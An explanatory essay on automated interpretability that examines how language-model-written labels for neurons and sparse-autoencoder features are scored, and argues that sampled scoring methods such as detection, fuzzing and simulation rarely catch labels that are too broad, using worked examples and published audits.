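# Counterexample search in checking feature labels

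## What does a feature label claim, and how is it scored?

In automated interpretability, one language model writes short descriptions of the inner parts of another. There can be hundreds of thousands or millions of these parts, too many for people to study one by one, so researchers have automated the checking as well. A language model grades each description by how well the description predicts a part's behaviour on a sample of text. Counterexample search is a different check, in which a person or a program deliberately looks for text on which the description is wrong. The argument for it is that a description can do well merely because the sample was easy, and that a real check means finding inputs where the description fails. On this view, finding them is open-ended creative work, much like writing the description. The strength of this argument depends on what a description claims about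 the network and what the usual grades measure.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. A neuron is one of the units that compute these updates. It has an activation, which is a single number, for every token. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can look at the tokens where its activation is high. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 use this method to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and then scored the descriptions, with 1 as the top score. Over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

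Part of the trouble is that most neurons respond to several quite different kinds of text (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). No short description fits such a mixture, so later researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, a fixed weighted mix of many neurons treated as one unit.

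The usual tool for finding these directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite the language model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Write x for the list of numbers that the language model holds for one token at one layer. In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, the SAE computes

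h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of h is one feature's activation on that token. The matching column of D is the feature's direction, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x out of those directions. Training adjusts W, b, D and c so as to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

as small as possible. The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds x. The second adds up the activations and multiplies them by a constant λ, so the SAE does best when it manages with only a few features at a time. For a sense of scale, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, worked with an SAE that turns 3,584 numbers per token into 16,384 features. Typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features fire on a given input, where "fire" means that the activation is above zero.

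### How a language model writes a label

Nothing in that training involves words. The SAE yields a numbered list of features, and somebody has to work out what feature 8603 responds to. The answer, in the form of a short natural-language description of the inputs on which the feature fires, is its label; papers also call it an explanation or an interpretation. (For one feature 8603, the label was "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue.")

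Paulo and colleagues ran a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of mostly web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fired at least once. They put double angle brackets around the firing tokens and listed the strength of each activation after the excerpt. They then gave this material to a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it to describe concisely what the examples had in common. One worked example in the prompt contains the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", with a label about common idioms in text of positive sentiment. Generating a million labels this way costs about $200.

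The feature fires in all forty excerpts, so the model that writes the label has no evidence of where the feature doesn't fire except the unmarked words around the marked ones. This gives it little basis for making the label narrow enough.

The label also depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Many pipelines use the ones with the highest activations. For one feature, this gave Paulo and colleagues a label about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. When they drew excerpts from the whole range of activations, the new label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A scoring model classified 93% of test passages correctly with the new label, against 74% with the narrower one. Drawing from a broader range can also make a label worse. For a feature that fires on descriptions of food and leftovers, the strongest excerpts produced a clear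 label, while a broader draw produced a confused one about prepositions and articles that was hardly better than guessing.

A trained model can also label a feature without seeing excerpts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe feature directions in words, then add a feature's direction to the model's internal activity to get a label. The training data still consists of labels made from excerpts, and Meng and colleagues had to filter these because they vary so much in reliability. They also grade the new labels by agreement with the excerpt-based ones (56.1% at best on one set of 1,000 features), and they acknowledge that such agreement does not show a label to be correct. Showing that requires checking the label against the network, with a stated definition of what counts as correct.

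### The claim and its two kinds of counterexample

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, supply the statement. They take a label E to stand for a set of strings, S(E). The label "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for a set that contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003" but also "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other ways of naming those years. Let a(q) be the activation on input q, and let Q be a set of test inputs. The label's claim is then:

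for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S(E).

Huang and colleagues wrote this for neurons, but it applies unchanged to SAE features. When an input spans several tokens, they use the largest activation among those tokens. Since an infinite set can't be listed, an experimenter uses a finite substitute for S(E) and adds inputs outside S(E), such as "pizza" or "$5.75", that should not activate the feature. Which inputs belong in S(E) can also be a matter of opinion. For example, "between 2000 and 2003" could be read as including or excluding 2000. Huang and colleagues include it, and remark that natural-language explanations often need further explanation.

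A label claims that the feature fires on an input if and only if the label covers that input. This claim can be false in only two ways. The label is too broad if it covers an input on which the feature does not fire, which statisticians call a false positive, or Type I error. The label is too narrow if the feature fires on an input that the label does not cover, which is a false negative, or Type II error.

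Taken strictly, one counterexample of either kind sinks the label. Hardly any label would survive that standard, so researchers count failures instead, with the label in the role of a predictor:

precision = (inputs in Q that the label covers and on which the feature fires) ÷ (inputs in Q that the label covers)

recall = (inputs in Q that the label covers and on which the feature fires) ÷ (inputs in Q on which the feature fires)

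Too-broad failures lower precision, and too-narrow failures lower recall. The F1 score, a common single figure, is the harmonic mean of the two.

A standard example goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's GPT-2 project. It credits co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the machine-written explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used a version of the example in a 2024 write-up of its labelling tools. Suppose a feature fires on the word "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. In an invented test set of 100 sentences containing "stop", the word follows "don't" in 30, follows "won't" in 20, and appears in other contexts in 50, such as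 "the bus stop" or "we stop at noon".

| Label | Sentences it covers | Of these, the feature fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing the 50 sentences of the "bus stop" kind from the test set raises the precision of the label "the word stop" to 1.00. The label is as wrong as before, but the test can no longer distinguish it from the correct one. Precision and recall depend on the test set as well as the label, so it matters a good deal who picks the test set and how.

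False positives, false negatives, precision and recall depend on whether the label or the feature is treated as the predictor. Some papers treat the feature as the predictor, starting with a concept and measuring how well the feature detects it. SAEBench, a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, does this when it measures feature absorption, a fault in which a feature has arbitrary gaps that other features fill. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the tokens beginning with S and inexplicably misses the other 5%. If the feature is the predictor, the missed tokens are false negatives and recall is 0.95. If the label "tokens that start with S" is the predictor, the same tokens are false positives and precision is 0.95. "Too broad" and "too narrow" are safer terms because they describe the label in either case.

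Some labels describe how a feature affects the model's output. For example, activating one feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation. To test such a label, a researcher has to intervene by changing the feature's activation, then observe what the model writes.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and generation

Sampled scoring grades a label by how well it predicts activations on text from a corpus, without deliberately searching for failures. As a substitute for S(E), it uses a scorer, which is a language model that reads the label and predicts where the feature fires. Every score therefore depends on both the label and the scorer. Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller scorer gives the same labels lower scores.

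Simulation is the oldest of these methods and comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 project. The scorer gets the label and an excerpt, and writes down a predicted activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted activations s and true activations a over the tokens i of the test excerpts:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) ÷ √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

where s̄ and ā are the means. A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the truth, whatever their scale. As Huang and colleagues describe the original set-up, there were ten excerpts per neuron, of which five contained its highest activations and five were random draws from GPT-2's training text. Nobody looked at the label when choosing them. The mixture saves money, since a purely random sample would have to be very large before a rare feature fired in it at all, but it tilts the score toward recall.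 EleutherAI makes the point with the running example: a scorer that has the label "the word stop" can predict a high activation on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation. Only a "stop" in some other setting would expose the error, and five random excerpts will seldom include one.

Detection asks less of the scorer. It reads a whole passage and answers yes or no: does the feature fire anywhere in it? In EleutherAI's 2024 recipe the researchers ranked the passages in which a feature fired by strength, cut the ranking into ten equal parts (deciles), and drew five passages from each, which made 50. They added 20 random passages on which the feature stayed silent, mixed them all up, and showed them to the scorer five at a time. Because the two groups differ in size, EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy:

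balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) ÷ 2

The true positive rate is the share of firing passages that the scorer marks yes, and the true negative rate is the share of silent passages that it marks no. A scorer that marks every passage yes would be right on 50 of the 70 passages, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Spreading the examples over deciles improves on simulation, because a label that fits only the strongest activations now scores lower on the weak ones. But balanced accuracy includes recall (the true positive rate) and not precision, and the two differ widely for rare features. Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, according to Paulo and colleagues. Suppose a feature fires in 1,000 passages out of a million, and its label has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.99. Balanced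 accuracy is 0.945, but the label would correctly pick out 900 passages and wrongly pick out 9,990, a precision of about 8%.

Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The scorer is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label. For each decile, EleutherAI drew seven firing passages and marked the right tokens in five and randomly chosen wrong tokens in the other two. This made 70 passages in all, and EleutherAI again took the balanced accuracy. For the "stop" feature, a correct item might mark "stop" in "please don't stop the music" and an incorrect one might mark "music". A scorer gets both right whether it is given the label "the word stop" or the correct label. Fuzzing can catch a label that fits the passage but not the token, but EleutherAI had doubts even about that. Its scorer "utterly fails" on the wrongly marked passages, perhaps because the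 task is too hard, although random tokens ought to be easy to spot.

A label can score well on one method and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues report a feature labelled as firing on verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer judged that a marked "is" fitted the label, but the label was too vague about context for it to tell which passages would contain an "is" on which the feature fired. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation requires the scorer to identify where in the address the feature fires. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

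All of these scores also agree with human ratings to some extent. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages, and the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent evidence that a scorer can stand in for a human reader, but the comparison doesn't test the choice of passages, because the raters judged each label only against the passages the researchers gave them.

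Generation scoring works in the opposite direction. A language model sees only the label and writes passages that should activate the feature; EleutherAI asked for ten. Researchers run these passages through the network, and the score is the share that activate the feature. If a passage follows the label but doesn't activate the feature, the label is too broad. For example, if the label is "the word stop" but the feature doesn't fire on "the bus stop is round the corner", that sentence exposes the failure. The test would miss it if all ten sentences happened to contain "don't stop", and EleutherAI warns of such gaps. Generation scoring cannot find labels that are too narrow. If the label is "stop after don't" but the feature also fires on "won't stop", ten sentences that follow the label would get a perfect score without testing "won't stop". When EleutherAI scored 300 labels of GPT-2 features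 this way, a significant fraction produced sentences that failed to activate the feature. The language model may have written poor examples, or the label may have left out necessary context, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

A complete test would need inputs drawn from both the label and the feature, and Huang and colleagues used both. To catch labels that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each label covers and put them into sentences. To catch labels that were too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and used GPT-3.5 to classify the text as covered by the label or not. They checked the material by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid. Even labels that had scored at least 0.8 on simulation had high error rates on this test.

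### Scoring practice in 2026

EleutherAI turned its 2024 code into a library named Delphi, which has become a baseline for newer work, including the agent in *automating interpretability with agents*. The default run described in EleutherAI's documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, records activations over 10 million tokens, has Llama 3.1 70B write the labels, and scores them by detection. Unlike the early recipe, Delphi reports F1 scores and confusion matrices, which count the four combinations of predicted and actual firing, so users can calculate precision and recall separately for their sample. Users have to turn on an option to include harder passages where the feature doesn't fire but the meaning is similar to that of passages where it does.

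Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse features with their labels and scores, uses fuzzing with balanced accuracy. SAEBench uses a form of detection with a much smaller test set.

| Recipe | Text on which the feature fires | Text on which it should not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, detection (2024) | 50 passages, five per decile | 20 random passages | balanced accuracy |
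| Paulo and colleagues, detection and fuzzing | 100 passages, ten per decile | 100 passages | accuracy |
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | 100 passages, ten from each of ten quantiles | 100 silent passages with random tokens marked | balanced accuracy |
| Karvonen and colleagues, detection | 2 strongest passages, 2 drawn with a preference for strong activations | 10 random passages | accuracy |

Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when a test has the same number of activating and non-activating passages, as Paulo and colleagues' test does, but they differ in SAEBench. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for SAEBench's score as the number of passages the scorer classifies correctly divided by the number of passages, although the accompanying sentence calls it average precision. If the feature doesn't activate on any of the ten random passages, a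 scorer that always answers no gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71, without reading the label. A SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore much less impressive than the same score on Neuronpedia.

Karvonen and colleagues designed the measure to compare whole SAEs, not to certify individual labels. They score 1,000 features per SAE with GPT-4o mini, which takes about nine minutes. Over that many features, the random variation from using only fourteen passages per test largely averages out. Averaging doesn't correct a weakness that all the tests share, which is that their ten random passages will rarely include a near miss, an input that closely resembles those on which the feature fires but on which it does not fire.

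Cost explains much of this practice. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 labels on 100 passages each with Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against $3,600 for the cheaper of two forms of simulation. At these prices a researcher can grade an entire dictionary and set aside the labels that fail even on easy text, which would be impossible with hand-made tests. Kim and colleagues do roughly this for their 16,384 features. They take 20 firing excerpts per feature, five from each of four activation levels, and collect labels from three different language models. They then score every label by detection, by fuzzing, and by an embedding score, which measures how similar in meaning the label is to each passage. Here too, the passages where the feature doesn't fire are random, and the Llama model that scores the labels also wrote a third of the labels. Kim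 and colleagues call the whole arrangement a self-referential loop, and built their system to bring human judgement back into it.

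## Can a wrong label score well on sampled text?

A wrong label keeps a high score if the sample contains no text where the label fails. It can also keep a high score when the sample does contain such text, because one failure among many passages barely changes the average score. Both happen often with features that fire rarely.

### The chance of drawing a counterexample

Huang and colleagues worked out the odds for OpenAI's GPT-2 project, which tested each label on a neuron's five strongest excerpts and five random ones. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". On a test set with equal numbers of both years, the label's precision is 0.50. The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so they can't reveal the error. Only a random excerpt containing "2001" can. If a fraction p of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least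 one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

Any one year is rare in a large corpus, so this chance is tiny, and the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

If a fraction p of passages are counterexamples to a label, n random passages will include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The label "the word stop" is wrong for a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If 0.1% of passages contain the word in some other setting, such as "the bus stop", the 20 random passages in EleutherAI's 2024 detection test will include at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 100 random passages, as in Paulo and colleagues' test, the chance is still below 10%. A 95% chance of seeing even one requires about 3,000 passages.

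Samples catch labels that are too narrow much more easily, because these tests draw many of their passages from the small part of the corpus where the feature fires. Suppose the feature also fires on "can't stop", which makes up 2% of its firings, and the label mentions only "don't" and "won't". Fifty firing passages will all miss "can't stop" with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The test therefore meets this failure about two times in three, against one time in fifty for the bus stop. (The value of p belongs to the corpus, and a case that is rare in web text may be common elsewhere.)

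### How much one counterexample costs

If the sample does include a "can't stop", missing that one passage out of 50 where the feature fires lowers the true positive rate by 0.02 and balanced accuracy by 0.01. A score of 0.94 instead of 0.95 won't make anyone suspicious of the label.

One "bus stop" sentence among 20 silent passages lowers balanced accuracy more, by 0.025, but only one test in fifty contains such a sentence, so the average loss is 0.0005. A bigger sample doesn't raise that average. With 3,000 silent passages, the test will contain about three "bus stop" sentences, which lower the true negative rate by 0.001 and balanced accuracy by 0.0005. Suppose the feature fires in another 0.1% of passages. Half of the passages that the label covers are then silent, so its precision is 0.50, but its balanced accuracy over the entire corpus, with no sampling error, is 0.9995.

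In this case the problem is the metric. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 metrics for this problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Their Missing Labels Test takes the inputs that a correct label covers and removes a random half, which makes the label too narrow. Their Extra Labels Test doubles the original set by adding random inputs, which makes the label too broad. Any sensible metric should give the damaged label a lower score. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The researchers ran both tests on vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

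They also took neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0. These are the results for real neurons on the metrics most relevant to feature labels.

| Metric | Score drops when the label loses half its inputs | Score drops when the label's inputs double | Ranking of correct over incorrect labels |
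|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% of neurons | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

Most of the failures occur because features fire rarely. If a feature fires on a fraction f of inputs, broadening a perfect label to match those inputs and an equal number of others lowers balanced accuracy by f / (2(1 − f)). This drop is less than 0.001 when f is below about 0.2%, as it is for most SAE features. The same change lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the feature is.

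The two correlation rows differ only in how the inputs were chosen. The top-and-random version, modelled on OpenAI's, takes 25 inputs from the most strongly activating 0.2% and 25 at random. This change alone takes correlation from the best metric in the table to the worst at ranking labels. F1 would have the same problem, because its good result depends on having firing and silent text in their natural proportions. In a test with 100 firing and 100 random silent passages, the expected number of "bus stop" sentences is 0.1, so the label "the word stop" would usually also get a perfect F1.

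These tests don't use a language model as scorer, and Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing them as necessary but not sufficient. Tests with real broader categories gave essentially the same results as those with random additions.

### Audits of labels that had scored well

Huang and colleagues randomly picked 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 on simulation, the top 0.6% of neurons in the project. They tested each label on sentences written to fit it and on corpus text where the neuron fired. Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall 0.50 and mean F1 0.56. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a class on Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not in one that began with "Thursday".

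The labels carried some information, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. But a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better label, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation shrinks when one quantity hardly varies. The audit also counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict test for neurons because nothing in their training pushes them to stay at zero on most text. That explains little of the result, though, since F1 rose only to 0.60 when Huang and colleagues fitted a threshold for each neuron. These figures come from a 2023 result about neurons and shouldn't be carried over to SAE features.

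Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the labels describe. They had GPT-2 XL complete prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced a neuron's activation with its value when the prompt says 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They tried this on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. Neurons chosen by their labels changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random, except on tasks about numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words did far better than either. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. A label can fail this test and still be right about when the neuron fires, which is the weaker claim that scores on sampled text measure.

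For SAE features, the closest thing to this audit is *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the single score with several so that a researcher can see in which way a label fails. Its clarity score measures how reliably passages written from the label activate the feature more strongly than random corpus text does, so, like generation scoring, it detects labels that are too broad. For the responsiveness and purity scores, a language model rates whether corpus passages from different activation levels express the label. Responsiveness is high if the passages that express it activate the feature more strongly than the rest. Purity falls if text that the label doesn't cover also activates the feature strongly, so it detects labels that are too narrow. A fourth score, faithfulness, measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept.

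One of their examples is a "bus stop" case from a real SAE. The feature is labeled "belt", but it fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience. Responsiveness and purity are high, but clarity is low because sentences about ordinary belts don't activate the feature. The first two scores use passages chosen by activation level, which presumably contain few ordinary belts, so they don't show the mistake, though a handful of sentences written for the test does.

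Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features like this in Gemma 2 2B, with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Neuronpedia's labels for an SAE with about 16,000 features averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. For one with about 65,000, clarity fell to 0.29 while the other two scores barely changed. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary splits concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to describe. The scores use different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure the share of labels that are too broad. A vague label or badly written test sentences would also lower clarity. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the labels named the right topic but left out the restriction.

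They also tested whether a high simulation score protects against these faults, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels came from a model trained to produce high-scoring labels. The top 10% by simulation score were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity.

### High scores without the label

The way some tests are built reveals the right answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia has stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 firing passages and 5 silent ones, far fewer than the 200-passage recipe. Neuronpedia cropped each firing passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of them. In silent passages, the marks almost always fall elsewhere. Chen therefore tried a rule that answers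 yes whenever the middle token is marked. The rule uses neither the label nor the text, yet it reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same tests. Counting the marks works nearly as well, at 0.969, because silent passages have 3.6 marks on average and firing passages have 1.9.

Chen found similar giveaways in other pipelines. EleutherAI's Delphi always marks the same position in a silent passage, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting activity on those five and none elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, although GPT-4 did not see the order. Separately, the label-writing model had already seen 10 of Delphi's 50 test passages for each feature. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so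 rules based on marks cannot be used there.

The result for Neuronpedia comes with some uncertainty. Its stored tests don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code and had to infer the version. If the marks in silent passages fell at random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, which is no longer clearly ahead of the language models. (The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on this.)

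The scorers also didn't necessarily exploit the giveaway. In a smaller set of 50 features, the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 items per scorer, and the scorers got most of those right. Chen also didn't show that the giveaway changes which features score highest. For 49 features, one model's scores on cropped passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on natural text. The sample is too small to rule out some reordering, but there's no sign of a large one.

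Chen controls for this by swapping labels between features. If a scorer does just as well with another feature's label, its score reflects the test and not the label. Chen cut 64-token windows from web text at random offsets, so that position gave no clue, and had models simulate the activations. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers, reached a mean correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were clearly using the labels, and the labels contained real information about the features. But a label that is too broad, such as "the word stop", would still pass this test easily, because it predicts far better than a label that belongs to a different feature.

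### High scores for features with random parts

A label can also score well on a feature of doubtful value. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while holding some of their parts at or near random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, even with 73,728 features, the chance that any given meaningful direction lies that close to one of the starting directions is practically zero.

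They then labelled 200 features per SAE and tested each label by detection on 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 random ones where it didn't. In their summary, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90, though the detailed results for one SAE design give 0.88 and 0.90. These scores come from single training runs. The result was much weaker when they fixed W, the weights that decide when a feature fires, with only about 30% of those features scoring above 0.7.

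This is stronger evidence about features than about labels. In the version that scored well, training could still adjust W, so the features could come to fire on recognisable kinds of text, and a label such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" may describe that text correctly. The high score doesn't establish that the language model itself uses the direction. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

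The experiment doesn't establish whether the labels for restricted SAEs are almost as accurate as the others, or whether they are worse and the test is too easy to reveal the difference. When random passages are the only text used that doesn't activate the feature, a label that is too broad would pass for either kind of SAE.

### What random samples are good for

There is still a strong case for sampled scoring. Many users want to know how well a label describes a feature on ordinary text, and a uniform random sample of that text estimates average accuracy without bias, with an error that shrinks predictably as the sample grows. A label that fails on one passage in a thousand will seldom mislead someone who reads ordinary text. Deliberate search can't estimate this average, because the failures it finds depend on who searched and where. For instance, the precision of 0.64 in Huang and colleagues'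 audit is an average over words and phrases that GPT-3.5 listed for each label, so it doesn't estimate how often a reader of web text would meet an error. Whether a single counterexample is enough to reject a label is a separate question, but for comparing whole SAEs the average is surely the more useful number.

However, this argument supports uniform samples, which the common methods don't use. OpenAI, EleutherAI, Neuronpedia and SAEBench all choose firing passages separately, because a rare feature would hardly ever fire in a uniform sample. Plain accuracy would also be useless on a uniform sample, because if a feature fires in 0.1% of passages, a scorer that always answers no is right 99.9% of the time.

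An uneven sample can still give an unbiased average if the researcher corrects for the unevenness. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, do this for neurons in image models, with paid online raters as the judges. Having people rate every image for one neuron would cost about $600, and a small uniform sample often contains no example of the concept at all. They therefore use a cheap model to guess which images show the concept, and draw more often the images that matter most to the correlation. They then weight each image by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its chance of selection in a uniform draw and q(x) its chance in the actual one. For any quantity h(x) that a researcher wants to average,

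E_p[h(x)] = E_q[h(x) · p(x)/q(x)]

so the weighted average has the same expected value as the uniform one. It reached similar accuracy with about 30 times fewer ratings.

Pipelines for SAE features could apply a correction of this kind, because they record how often each feature fires. But the correction also shows how weak the evidence from silent passages is. Suppose a feature fires in 0.1% of passages and the scorer makes no mistakes on 100 firing and 100 silent ones. At 95% confidence, the true error rate on silent passages could still be up to about 3%. At that rate, the label would cover about 30 silent passages for every one on which the feature fires. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a precision anywhere between about 3% and 100%.

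More passages would narrow the range only if the scorer made almost no errors. In a comparison by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's ratings matched those of the larger GPT-4o on 93.4% of the passages in which GPT-4o found no trace of the concept. If a scorer wrongly marks the other 6.6% as containing the concept, a flawless label for the same feature will appear to have a precision of about 1.5%. People aren't necessarily more accurate. The online raters in the image study were wrong about 13% of the time.

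It helps to draw the random sample from the passages that the label covers instead. For "the word stop", a text search will find them. If the feature doesn't activate on half of these passages, the chance that it activates on all 20 in a random sample is about one in a million. Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of precision, just as a random sample of passages that activate the feature does for recall. This is harder for a label about kindness and positive traits, because no text search will return the right passages. A language model has to pick them out of the corpus, with the same error rate as before, and someone then has to check its choices by hand.

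## What do rare contexts and weak activations hide?

A label's score on sampled text applies only to the corpus the text came from. If the feature also fires on a kind of writing that the corpus barely contains, the label will leave that out and the test won't reveal the omission. A label can also miss weak activations, because many researchers write labels from the passages where a feature fires most strongly. The two gaps are related, because a feature's strongest activations in one corpus may be weak compared with those in another.

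### The same neuron on different corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the first gap in BERT, a language model from 2018. They treated each of the 768 numbers that its last layer uses to represent a sentence as a neuron, and read the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported a historical event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of coats and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

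Bolukbasi and colleagues drew sets of ten sentences from four corpora. Each set held either the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a random selection. Two annotators, who didn't know which kind of set they were reading, both found a shared pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random ones. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions in BERT's activity produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

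Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of the space of sentence representations, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. In another corpus, the furthest sentences lie elsewhere and share a different topic. Their activations may also be much weaker. Between pairs of corpora, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of cases.

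Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. For about a quarter of word-neuron pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in a single corpus. This held in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far above chance. These results are also specific to BERT's neurons. SAE training searches for directions that are rarely active, so there's no reason to expect SAE features to behave as badly as random directions.

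*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a more varied corpus offers some protection when studying neurons that predict a particular next word. It used text from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and the passages that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of them. A pattern that holds across several kinds of text is better evidence than one found only on Quora. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead if its highest activations all occur in one kind of text.

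A large, varied dataset doesn't help much if the researcher reads only the strongest examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model, Pythia-70M, that fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases in 300 million tokens of the Pile. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A simple label based on those 20 examples would miss nearly everything else the neuron does.

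Gurnee and colleagues found many of their neurons by training classifiers to predict a property of the text from a single neuron. A few neurons each seemed to detect the names of athletes in one sport. They then averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons respond to anything connected with their sport, including names, but the hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada. "Names of hockey players" would have been a reasonable label on a dataset of people's names, because it would contain no text about Canadian cities to contradict the label.

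Another neuron's activations separated the titles of scientific papers from other tokens with an F1 above 0.95. But Gurnee and colleagues found that less than half of its firings were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. Section titles are so rare that a random sample of tokens outside paper titles hardly includes any. The usual tests for SAE features would have done better here, because they sample passages where the feature fires, and more than half of those would have contradicted the label.

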